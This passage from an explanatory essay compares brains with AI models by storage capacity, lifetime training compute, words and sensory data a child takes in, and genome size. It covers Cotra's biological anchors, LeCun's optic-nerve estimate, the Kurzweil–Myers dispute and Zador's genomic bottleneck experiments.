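| Facts seen 100 times, among junk | 0.05 | 5e10 | 50 |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 8e11 | 800 |
| Facts seen 100 times, no junk | 1 | 1e12 | 1,000 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, no junk | 2 | 2e12 | 2,000 |
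| Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6e12 | 3,600 |

Every row is above Landauer's figure for a person, and even the last is 130 times smaller than the lower synapse figure of 4.7e14 bits. The models that Morris and colleagues filled with random tokens had at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Even so, the ranking would change only if the true values were far from the measured ones. For the trillion-parameter model to match 1e14 synapses, the synapses would have to store less than 0.04 bits each on average. Some theoretical models of synapses might allow that, but the measurements of synapse size provide no evidence for it.

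The figures of 4.7 bits per synapse and 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter are close, but they measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the states that a single synapse can take, and the matching figure for a 16-bit parameter is 16 bits. Morris and colleagues measured how much a whole network stored at that precision, which was 3.5 bits per parameter, or about a fifth of the maximum. If brains also used a fifth, a synapse would store about one bit. Nobody has measured that fraction in a brain. Even at one bit per synapse, the brain would have nearly 30 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter model.

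### Capacity, content and usable knowledge

Capacity is the most a system could store, content is what it has stored, and usable knowledge is what it can retrieve and apply. A new hard disk has capacity but no content, and an encrypted file without its key is content that nobody can use. Synapse counts estimate capacity, while Landauer measured the part of usable knowledge that shows up in a memory test. Dividing usable knowledge by capacity, as Hinton's comparison in effect does, doesn't give the efficiency of learning unless the brain's capacity is full.

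The content a language model stores can differ greatly from its usable knowledge. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until their capacity is full, then begin to learn general patterns instead. They mention a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold less than 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot have memorised most of that text. The general patterns a model learns can be more useful than stored text. For example, a model that has learned to add can answer sums that were not in its training data, and a count of memorised sums would not include this ability.

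The choice of measure changes how large a model a forecaster would call brain-sized. Landauer's 1e9 bits would fit in 500 million parameters at 2 bits each, while matching synapses one for one takes 1e14 to 1e15 parameters. Models with 500 million parameters exist and fall far short of human ability, so storing as much as a person remembers is not enough to match it. But DeepSeek-V3, with less than 1 percent as many parameters as the brain has synapses, can write software and answer questions on more subjects than any one person knows. For work of that kind, a forecast based on reaching 1e14 parameters would give too late a date.

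## A human lifetime as a training run: operations, words or sensory data

People take two or three decades to learn what a working adult needs to know. If growing up corresponds to a model's training, the amount of training a person gets may indicate how much a human-level machine would need. Forecasters have measured that amount in operations, in words and in bytes of sensory data. A current language model gets more training than a person when measured in operations or words, but the comparison in bytes depends on where in the nervous system one measures the sensory data.

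### The lifetime anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the term "lifetime anchor" for the number of operations a brain performs from birth to peak productivity. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she meant roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She assumed that an intelligent person takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs about 1e24 operations in that time.

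That was about ten times the computing used in the largest training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The total depends much less on the length of the training period than on the brain's speed. Ending the count at age 18 would lower the total by less than a factor of two, while Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain's speed gives totals from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

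Cotra thought that even a forecaster who accepted this anchor should raise it by about three orders of magnitude, to 1e27 FLOP, though she called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. Among her reasons for raising it was that existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read without a break. AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, needed 200.

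A model that uses ten times as many FLOP per second usually has about ten times as many parameters. It therefore needs more data as well, so total training compute rises about a hundredfold. Cotra expected a transformative model to use ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain, which would account for two of the three orders of magnitude.

Her third reason came from Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and Cotra thought training a model was more like making something than running it. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about things like faces or the edges of objects. Researchers would have to find out how to build these into a model, or the model would have to learn them.

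Cotra thought there was a 50 percent chance that 1e27 FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model if the lifetime anchor was the right one. She doubted that it was, because trends in how much data models need for their size implied much more compute. For the anchor to hold, a transformative model might have to run on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, at most a thousandth of her figure for the brain, and learn from feedback that arrived within seconds. Or a brain-sized model would have to learn from far less data than the trends suggested.

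She also argued that if the anchor were right, a company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, which many companies could have afforded. This argument looks weaker now because AI companies have since spent that much on single training runs. The fact that nobody had done so by 2020 showed little about what such a run could achieve.

### After 1e24

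Developers soon passed the unadjusted anchor. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), developers have trained leading models with more than 1e25 FLOP since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. That is about 500 lifetimes at Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and about five at the top of his range.

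Large runs have also become routine. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center of the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At 1e25 FLOP or more per run, that is at least 200 lifetimes' worth of operations a month.

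GPT-4 did not transform the economy in Cotra's sense, so a lifetime's worth of operations was not enough to do so with the training methods of 2023. This leaves open how many operations a better method would need, and the estimate of 1e24 could still be right for people.

Cotra's adjusted figure of 1e27 FLOP is harder to test. It is twice Grok 4's total, so if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, one would reach it about five months after Grok 4. Companies often keep these totals secret, so one of them may already have trained a model with that much compute. Raising the anchor from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP delays the forecast by a little over four years at that growth rate, and by 20 years if compute doubles every two years.

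More training compute does not always produce a better model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because it took a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. GPT-5 was still the best model available when it came out in August 2025.

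GPT-3 is a good example of how much the unit can matter. It has 175 billion parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was

6 × 1.75e11 parameters × 3e11 tokens ≈ 3e23 FLOP

GPT-3's training used only a third of the operations a brain performs in a lifetime, but covered 100 lifetimes of reading. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3e14 operations in the third of a second it takes to read a token, while GPT-3's training used about 1e12 per token. If these figures are right, GPT-3 used far more text than a person does but did far less computation on each token.

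### Words heard and words read

A lifetime of continuous reading is a generous measure, because children encounter much less language than that. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 24 to 84 million by age 12. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a rough upper limit of a million words a month, which comes to 144 million by the same age.

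DeepSeek trained its 2026 model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is about 25 trillion words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token, or 170,000 to 1 million times as many as a child hears by age 12. Reading them at Cotra's speed would take 11,000 lifetimes, compared with 100 for GPT-3's training data. The gap in operations is much smaller. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so its main training run took about 1e25 FLOP, or ten lifetimes' worth.

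A forecaster who estimated the training needed for human-level AI from the number of words a child hears would have expected it far too early. The original transformer was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, more language than dozens of children combined hear by age 12, but it could only translate.

Part of the gap exists because a language model learns much more than a person does. V4-Pro's training text covers many languages and thousands of specialist subjects, more than any person learns. If the model's knowledge matched that of a thousand people with different specialities, it would have used only 170 to 1,000 times as many words as a person does for each person's worth of knowledge. Nobody has a good way to measure how many people's knowledge the model covers, but the correction could plausibly be large.

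Researchers have tried to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learner's quality by training models on child-sized amounts of text. The best-known effort is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes its standard rules, which limit the training text to 10 or 100 million words and let a model go through it ten times. The rules don't limit FLOP, so entrants can use more computation to make up for having less text.

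Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts of the speech that particular children heard. These came from videos recorded from the children's point of view, between the ages of six months and three years, in 20 English-speaking families. The researchers trained small models on each family's transcripts separately and on all of them combined, about 2.8 million tokens. On a grammar test where guessing would score 50 percent, a 124-million-parameter model averaged 55 percent when trained on one family and 67 percent when trained on all 20. On a test of everyday knowledge about people and objects, it scored 50 percent in both cases.

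The combined transcripts contain roughly as many words as a child hears in a year. Children of that age already know a good deal about people and objects, but they learn by seeing and handling things as well as hearing about them. A model trained only on transcripts has no experience of seeing or handling things, so its poor score does not show that its learning method is worse than a child's.

### LeCun's four-year-old

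Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children learn from an enormous amount of data, most of it visual. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records his calculation from 2024. He put the training text of a large language model at 1e13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2e13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second:

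16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2e7 bytes per second ≈ 1e15 bytes

By this count the child has taken in 50 times as much data as the model.

LeCun's figures have changed since then. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at one megabyte per second and the model's text at 1e14 bytes. He also rounded the child's total up to 1e14 bytes, although the multiplication gives 5.8e13. In this version, the child and the model have about the same amount of data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* also gives 1e14 bytes, but as the size of all the text on the internet, and gives 400,000 years as the time needed to read it.

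LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn from something richer than text, such as video. But his own approach to video suggests that counting raw bytes exaggerates what a child can learn from them, because the optic nerve's bytes include plenty of unpredictable detail. As The Next Web explains, a program that tries to predict every pixel of the next frame fails because too much of the detail is unpredictable. LeCun's method, JEPA, instead predicts a more abstract description of the scene, which leaves out that detail.

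### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured information by what people do with it. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives ten bits per second. The biologists found similar rates in very different activities. For example, a Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds:

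65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

A champion at memorising packs of cards reached 18 bits per second. Most of the other rates were between 5 and 50, and Zheng and Meister use 10 bits per second as a round figure.

The senses take in far more. Each eye has 6 million cones, its colour-sensitive cells, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. If each of the optic nerve's million fibres carries 50 spikes per second, at about two bits per spike, the nerve transmits 100 million bits per second, which Zheng and Meister treat as a maximum. That is 12.5 megabytes per second for one eye, or 25 for both. LeCun's figure of 20 megabytes per second is close to this maximum. To transmit two megabytes per second from both eyes combined, each fibre would need to carry only four spikes per second.

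We can apply these rates to LeCun's four-year-old, who has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.76e7 seconds. At two bytes per token, V4-Pro's training text is 6.6e13 bytes.

| Where one measures | Rate | Child's total, bytes | Child ÷ V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, both eyes | 400 megabytes/s | 2.3e16 | 350 |
| Optic nerves, maximum | 25 megabytes/s | 1.4e15 | 22 |
| Optic nerves, lower estimate | 2 megabytes/s | 1.2e14 | 1.7 |
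| Behaviour | 10 bits/s | 7.2e7 | 1/900,000 |
| Lasting memory (Landauer's rate) | 2 bits/s | 1.4e7 | 1/4,600,000 |

At two megabytes per second, the child has taken in nearly twice as much data as the model. If the rate is ten bits per second, the child has used 72 megabytes and the model has had about 900,000 times as much. The child's two totals differ by a factor of 1.6 million, so the choice of rate changes whether the child or the model appears to learn from less data.

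The comparison at ten bits per second adjusts only the child's figure for the predictability of English, so it overstates the ratio of the model's data to the child's. With the model's text also adjusted, at four characters per token and one bit per character, it contains about 1.6e13 bytes of information. That is still about 230,000 times the child's total.

A larger problem is that the ten-bit rate leaves out most of what a learner might use. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. It also excludes the years of visual experience the typist needs to recognise letters at a glance. LeCun's comparison is more consistent because the optic nerve's rate counts everything available to the child, just as a training set includes everything available to the model.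 However, the comparison treats a byte of vision as equal to a byte of text.

The model may also retain far more than the child does, which would make its larger training set less surprising. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters could hold 50,000 times what the child retains at Landauer's rate.

### Redundant images and learning without sight

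Much visual data is repetitive, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike, and so do successive moments. At two megabytes per second, a child who spends an hour in a familiar room takes in 7.2 gigabytes and may learn almost nothing new. Some repetition is useful, because a learner can discover a pattern only if one part of the data helps to predict another. But text records what people thought worth writing down, so a learner probably gets more from a byte of text than from a byte of visual data.

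Zheng and Meister considered whether children might absorb a lot of visual information without being aware of it. Their main example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of at every angle, and their visual cortex partly adapted. Zheng and Meister calculated the information in this change as

log2(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits

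They argue that other general features of scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe. These features are much the same across the field of view, so the brain does not have to learn them separately for each point. This seems right for the features they discuss, but a child also learns what thousands of objects look like and how they move. The experiment doesn't show how many bits that takes.

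People born blind provide a more direct test. They receive no images through the optic nerve, yet can learn to speak, reason and do most kinds of intellectual work as well as anyone else. Human intelligence therefore doesn't require the 1e14 or 1e15 bytes in LeCun's calculation. Blind children still learn from sound, touch and their own movements, so this doesn't show that text alone would be enough. But the auditory nerve has only about 30,000 fibres, compared with a million in the optic nerve, so a calculation based on hearing would give a much smaller total than LeCun's. Sight may still be important for machines that do visual work, such as driving.

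### Whether evolution counts as training

All these totals count from birth. If a baby's brain already contains the results of evolution, comparing a child with an untrained model leaves out most of the child's preparation. Three researchers discussed this problem in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it can't have learned from experience. He described the first stage of a language model's training as a crude substitute for evolution, because it gives the model a starting point for later learning. On this view, the trillions of training tokens correspond partly to the history of the species, and a child's few million words are more like the examples given to a trained model for a new task.

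Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, accepted that evolution could explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. He doubted that it could explain their ability in language, mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for in much detail. People still learn them from little data, so he concluded that the brain probably has a better general learning method. He also noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but this example is weaker because the teenager already has years of practice at seeing and moving.

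Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, suggested that evolution mainly shaped what the brain tries to learn. A training program usually has one simple goal, such as predicting the next token. The brain may have many built-in goals and rewards that become active at different ages and direct a child's attention to faces, voices or other people's reactions. This would help explain how a genome too small to list the brain's connections could still make learning much faster. The explanation is plausible, but researchers have not yet identified most of these goals or shown that they would enable a language model to learn from as few words as a child does.

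The estimated compute savings from a better learning method also depend on the unit. If V4-Pro could learn what it needed from 100 million words, read once, its training would take about 4e19 FLOP instead of 1e25. Training compute growing fivefold a year takes nearly eight years to increase by that much, which is more than five orders of magnitude. But people may need so few words partly because their brains perform more operations per word. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4e23 operations by age 12, or 4e15 for each of 100 million words heard. V4-Pro's training used about 4e11 per word, one ten-thousandth as many. A machine that learned from as few words as a child might therefore need nearly as many operations as the lifetime anchor implies.

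## The genome as a program: bytes, lines of code and parameters

Whatever evolution prepared a newborn's brain to do or to learn, it passed on mainly through DNA. The amount of DNA is unusually easy to express in computing units:

3e9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.5e8 bytes

One copy of the human genome takes up 750 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds. Everyone has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so similar that storing the second as a list of differences takes only a few more megabytes. Some forecasters have concluded from this small figure that the brain's design is short enough for programmers to write. Others have suggested that a human-level model might need far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

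### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Kurzweil made the best-known estimate of the brain's design as software in 2010. Gizmodo reported his calculation, which starts from a rounded figure of 800 million bytes:

after compression: 50 million bytes

half of that for the brain: 25 million bytes

as software: 1 million lines of code

Terry Sejnowski, who headed a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. That would be a small program by industrial standards. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has around 40 million lines. Kurzweil had earlier used an even lower figure. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) records him saying that a genome of "only twelve million bytes" specifies the brain.

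### How far the genome compresses

Kurzweil justified the compression by pointing to repeated sequences such as Alu. Alu is about 300 base pairs long and occurs about a million times, so its copies make up a tenth of the genome. Storing it only once would save at most 10 percent. Repeats of all kinds make up about half of the genome, and deleting them all would still leave about 375 million bytes. A lossless compressor can't delete them, because it has to reproduce the original exactly. The copies have mutated separately for millions of years, and the compressor has to record their differences.

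Actual compressors save much less than Kurzweil assumed. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) compressed a complete human genome to about 539 million bytes, the best result up to that time. That is 1.4 bits per base pair, about 30 percent less than the 2 bits needed without compression. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports 1.47 bits for a small language model trained on DNA. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes would require 0.13 bits per base pair, about one eleventh of the *JARVIS3* figure.

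We can't prove that a compressor has found the shortest description, so a shorter one may exist. But it is very unlikely to be as short as 50 million bytes, because mutations build up at random where DNA does nothing important, and random letters have no pattern for a compressor to use.

Genome files can be much smaller if the receiving computer already stores another human genome. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) describes a tool that reduces one person's genome to about 4 megabytes by listing only its differences from a standard genome, and reports shortening that list by a further 11 percent. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) describes a newer program that fitted two people's sequences into 35.6 megabytes. These files record how one person differs from another, so they are useless for building a person without the standard genome.

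### How much of the genome matters

A better argument for a figure near 50 million bytes is that most of the genome probably does little. When a mutation damages useful DNA, natural selection tends to remove it, so useful sequences change more slowly than the rest. Biologists call these sequences constrained. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared human DNA with that of 33 other mammals and found that about 7 percent was constrained. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* also allowed for sequences that have gained or lost a function during evolution. Its estimate gives

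0.082 × 7.5e8 bytes ≈ 6.2e7 bytes

or 62 million bytes, close to Kurzweil's figure. Studies of this kind range from 3 to 15 percent, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, which corresponds to 22 to 112 million bytes.

ENCODE, a large project to map activity across the genome, estimated that 80 percent of it, or 600 million bytes, is functional. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or certain proteins attached to it. *The Case for Junk DNA* reports that critics found this definition extremely loose. *On causal roles and selected effects* also identifies a logical error. Useful genes show these activities, but molecules in a cell often interact by accident, so DNA that shows them isn't necessarily useful. The lungfish genome is also 60 times larger than ours, which is hard to explain if animals need most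 of their DNA.

The smaller share is the better choice for forecasting, because a sequence that can change freely without harming the animal can't contain much of the brain's design. Even 62 million bytes may be too high for the constrained part, since some positions work equally well with more than one letter and so carry less than two bits.

### The brain's share and the length of a line

Nobody has measured what share of the genome is for the brain. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, but many of them do routine work that every cell needs. Whether to count those genes depends on whether the software has to grow a brain or only do what a brain does. Kurzweil used half of the genome. Using a tenth would divide his result by five, and using the whole genome would double it.

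Kurzweil converts bytes to lines of code at 25 bytes per line, a figure that is unexplained in the reported calculation. A typical line of code might have 40 characters, at one byte each, but code compresses well, and his bytes are already compressed. If a compressed line took 10 bytes, 25 million bytes would be 2.5 million lines.

| Part of the genome kept | Bytes | Half for the brain | Lines at 25 bytes each |
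|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained DNA, lowest estimate (3%) | 22 million | 11 million | 450,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 50 million | 25 million | 1 million |
| Constrained DNA (8.2%) | 62 million | 31 million | 1.2 million |
| All, with the best lossless compression | 539 million | 270 million | 11 million |
| ENCODE's functional DNA (80%) | 600 million | 300 million | 12 million |
| All, uncompressed | 750 million | 375 million | 15 million |

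The results differ by a factor of about 33, a narrow range compared with estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code is a reasonable conversion of the constrained DNA, although the compression step he used to reach it doesn't work. The more serious dispute is whether the genome's size limits the size of the software at all.

### The exchange with Myers

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He argued that it contains molecular tools and the logic that switches them on and off. The brain then develops through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a small part of those interactions. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, and he considered the program to be the whole process of development.

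One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. He said Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes, yet biologists had to do experiments to learn what it does, because its effects depend on the other proteins it interacts with. The 12-byte figure is a little unfair. The protein's sequence takes 138 bytes, since three base pairs specify each amino acid, and Kurzweil expected to save space on repeats rather than on genes. But Myers's main point still holds, because biologists can't tell from the sequence alone what the protein does in a living cell.

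Kurzweil replied that he had mentioned the genome's size to answer people who thought comparable software would need trillions of lines of code, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. In a passage quoted by *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he argued that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a module containing four types of neuron about ten billion times.

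In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that the size of a seed can't limit the complexity of a process if later steps keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show how complex the software it runs will be, and a perfect copy of the processor wouldn't include any games. He also denied that the brain's modules are true repeats, because every pyramidal neuron has its own shape and connections, and the genome doesn't specify these differences.

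*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* found merit on both sides but agreed more with Myers, because a brain never exists without an environment. For instance, the visual cortex needs visual input to develop normally, and depth perception requires early experience with both eyes.

The dispute becomes easier to judge if the sources of information are listed separately:

information in a brain ≤ genome + egg cell + input from outside + chance events

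Myers's computer games belong to the third term, because somebody has to write them and load them onto the machine. They are a good analogy for what a brain learns, but they don't show that growth by itself adds information. A process that follows fixed rules without outside input adds no information in this sense, even when the result is as intricate as the endlessly detailed fractal that a few lines of code can draw.

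Chance events add information, and they account for many of the differences between neurons. But someone building a working brain doesn't have to copy them. Identical twins have almost the same genome but different wiring, and both brains work. A program could fill in such details with random numbers. Outside input matters more, but a machine could receive it as training data, so programmers wouldn't have to write it.

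Kurzweil therefore seems right that the innate part of the design is short compared with trillions of lines of code, but Myers also seems right that knowing its length does little to help anyone understand it. Kurzweil's list also left out the egg cell.

### What information theory settles

The usual measure of how much information an object contains is its Kolmogorov complexity. *The complexity landscape of viral genomes* defines this as the length of the shortest program that produces the object on a given general-purpose machine and then stops. For an object x and a machine U,

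K_U(x) = length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

The measure depends on the machine. If V is another general-purpose machine, then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two machines but not on x. The constant is the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. With two ordinary computers and a large file, c is usually small enough to ignore.

For the genome, c could be larger than the genome itself. The machine that reads DNA is a living cell, at first a fertilised egg inside a mother's body. A computer would need a translator that works out what such a cell does with its DNA, including how proteins fold and interact. Myers noted in 2010 that nobody could predict how a protein folds from its sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020, with a network of about 93 million parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, that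 network takes more space than all the constrained DNA, and it covers only one step of development.

A much shorter translator may exist, since the laws of physics take little space to write down and the genome produces most of the cell's machinery. But a program that grew a brain from physics alone would have to simulate individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom put the rate for the molecules of an adult brain at 1e43 FLOP/s. At that rate, simulating nine months of growth would take about 2e50 FLOP, so a shorter program can be far too slow to run.

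The same DNA can also carry different amounts of information in different surroundings. *Information theory in molecular biology* gives the example of the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, which lives in soft tissue that supplies many of the chemicals it needs, so sequences that were useful to its ancestors no longer carry information for it. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* similarly argues that a gene "codes" for a protein only if the cell provides the right conditions.

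A short program can also be extremely hard to find. No general method can compute the shortest program for an object, and there are too many possible programs to try them all. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 programs of that length, a number with 60 million digits. The human genome is the result of a very long evolutionary search. The number of lines measures how much programmers would have to type, but is almost no help in estimating how long it would take them to work out what to type.

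### Too small to list the wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the size of the genome to draw a conclusion about the brain itself. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how much space a full list of the brain's connections would take. With 1e11 neurons to choose from, naming the target of one synapse takes log2(1e11), or about 37 bits, so the list needs

1e14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7e15 bits

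The human genome has about 6 billion bits, which is 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. Zador describes the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, though his own figures give slightly less. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* would have plenty of room, because it holds about 200 million bits and the worm's 302 neurons allow about 91,000 possible connections, at one bit each.

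Zador concluded that the human genome must contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of every connection. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. More useful rules can rely on molecular labels, so that a growing axon grows towards cells with a particular surface marker. The brain also seems to use similar circuits in many places, as Kurzweil had argued.

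Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck, and thought that the genome can still encode a great deal of behaviour. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He took such cases as evidence that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than from clever learning.

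The calculation rules out a complete list of connections in the genome, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much of the wiring comes from development and how much from experience. A very short rule can specify a huge grid, even though a list of the grid's connections would be long, so an animal could be born with the whole grid. Some of the wiring also depends on chance.

### The genomic-bottleneck experiments

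Zador and his colleagues then tested whether a small "genome" could specify a much larger network that worked without training (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They gave every neuron in an ordinary artificial network a label made of ones and zeros. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generated the whole large network.

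The researchers improved the two networks in turn:

1. They trained the large network briefly on its task.
2. They trained the small network to predict the resulting connection strengths.
3. They replaced the large network's connections with those predictions, and started again.

They repeated this cycle 500 times for a network that recognised handwritten digits, then tested the large network exactly as the small one had generated it.

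| Task | Connections and other parameters | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the result depended on how the connections were arranged and not just on the mix of strong and weak ones. The method did even better on the video game BeamRider, where a network kept nearly all its skill after roughly 3,500-fold compression.

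These innate skills did little to help the networks learn. In the photograph test, the generated networks started ahead but improved at the same rate as ordinary ones. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections, apparently because it had to unlearn the digits first. But connections generated for the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as the full set did, although the small networks that generated them had 92 times fewer parameters.

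The compression also seemed to prevent some odd solutions. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary networks often moved the animal forward in strange ways, such as sliding it on its back. Networks generated at 4.9-fold compression made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. On two simple tasks, the generated networks did as well as directly trained ones and were far easier to compress.

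The best compression factor is still about 170 times smaller than the 600,000 in Zador's calculation. The method could in principle compress larger networks much more, because adding one binary digit to the labels doubles the number of neurons they can distinguish. A bigger limitation is that the researchers used the trained connections to correct the small network directly. Animals can't write what they learn back into their genes, so evolution has to find wiring rules without such corrections. The experiments show that compact wiring rules exist for some simple tasks, but not how hard it would be for evolution to find them, or for engineers to find rules for a whole brain.

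### The genome anchor

Cotra used the size of the genome to estimate training compute. Evolution searched through small genomes that produce large brains, rather than directly through all possible brains. If AI researchers could do the same, Cotra reasoned, they might need to train only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or 7.5e8. She allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

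She assumed that the model would run at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person has in one second. The most important remaining assumption is the horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change to it helped. Evolution judges a genome by whether its owner survives and reproduces, which takes years, so Cotra used a range of one to 32 years with an average of about five, or 1.6e8 seconds. With one such test for each parameter, training would take

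1e16 FLOP per second × 1.6e8 seconds × 7.5e8 tests ≈ 1.2e33 FLOP

Her own median, which corresponds to 2.5 tests per parameter, was about 3e33 FLOP, or six million times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training compute would take just under ten years to grow that much if it increased fivefold a year, and 45 years if it doubled every two years.

The choice of a byte as the unit is arbitrary. Keeping the other assumptions and one test per parameter, other choices give:

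| What sets the number of parameters | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DNA, one parameter per byte | 6.2e7 | 1e32 |
| Whole genome, one parameter per byte (Cotra) | 7.5e8 | 1.2e33 |
| Whole genome, one parameter per base pair | 3e9 | 5e33 |
| Whole genome, one parameter per bit | 6e9 | 1e34 |
| Cotra's estimate for an ordinary brain-sized network | 3e14 | 5e38 |

Counting one parameter per base pair is arguably the best match for the whole genome, since a base pair can hold two bits and Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models store about two bits of usable knowledge per parameter. But all the genome-based figures are within two orders of magnitude of one another, while replacing the genome with a brain-sized network raises the figure by more than five orders of magnitude.

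The horizon length matters even more. If a test took one second instead of five years, the total would fall by eight orders of magnitude to 7.5e24 FLOP, less than developers have used to train many existing models. The anchor's high compute estimate therefore comes mainly from the assumption that feedback in training must be as slow as it was in evolution.

### Cotra's two readings

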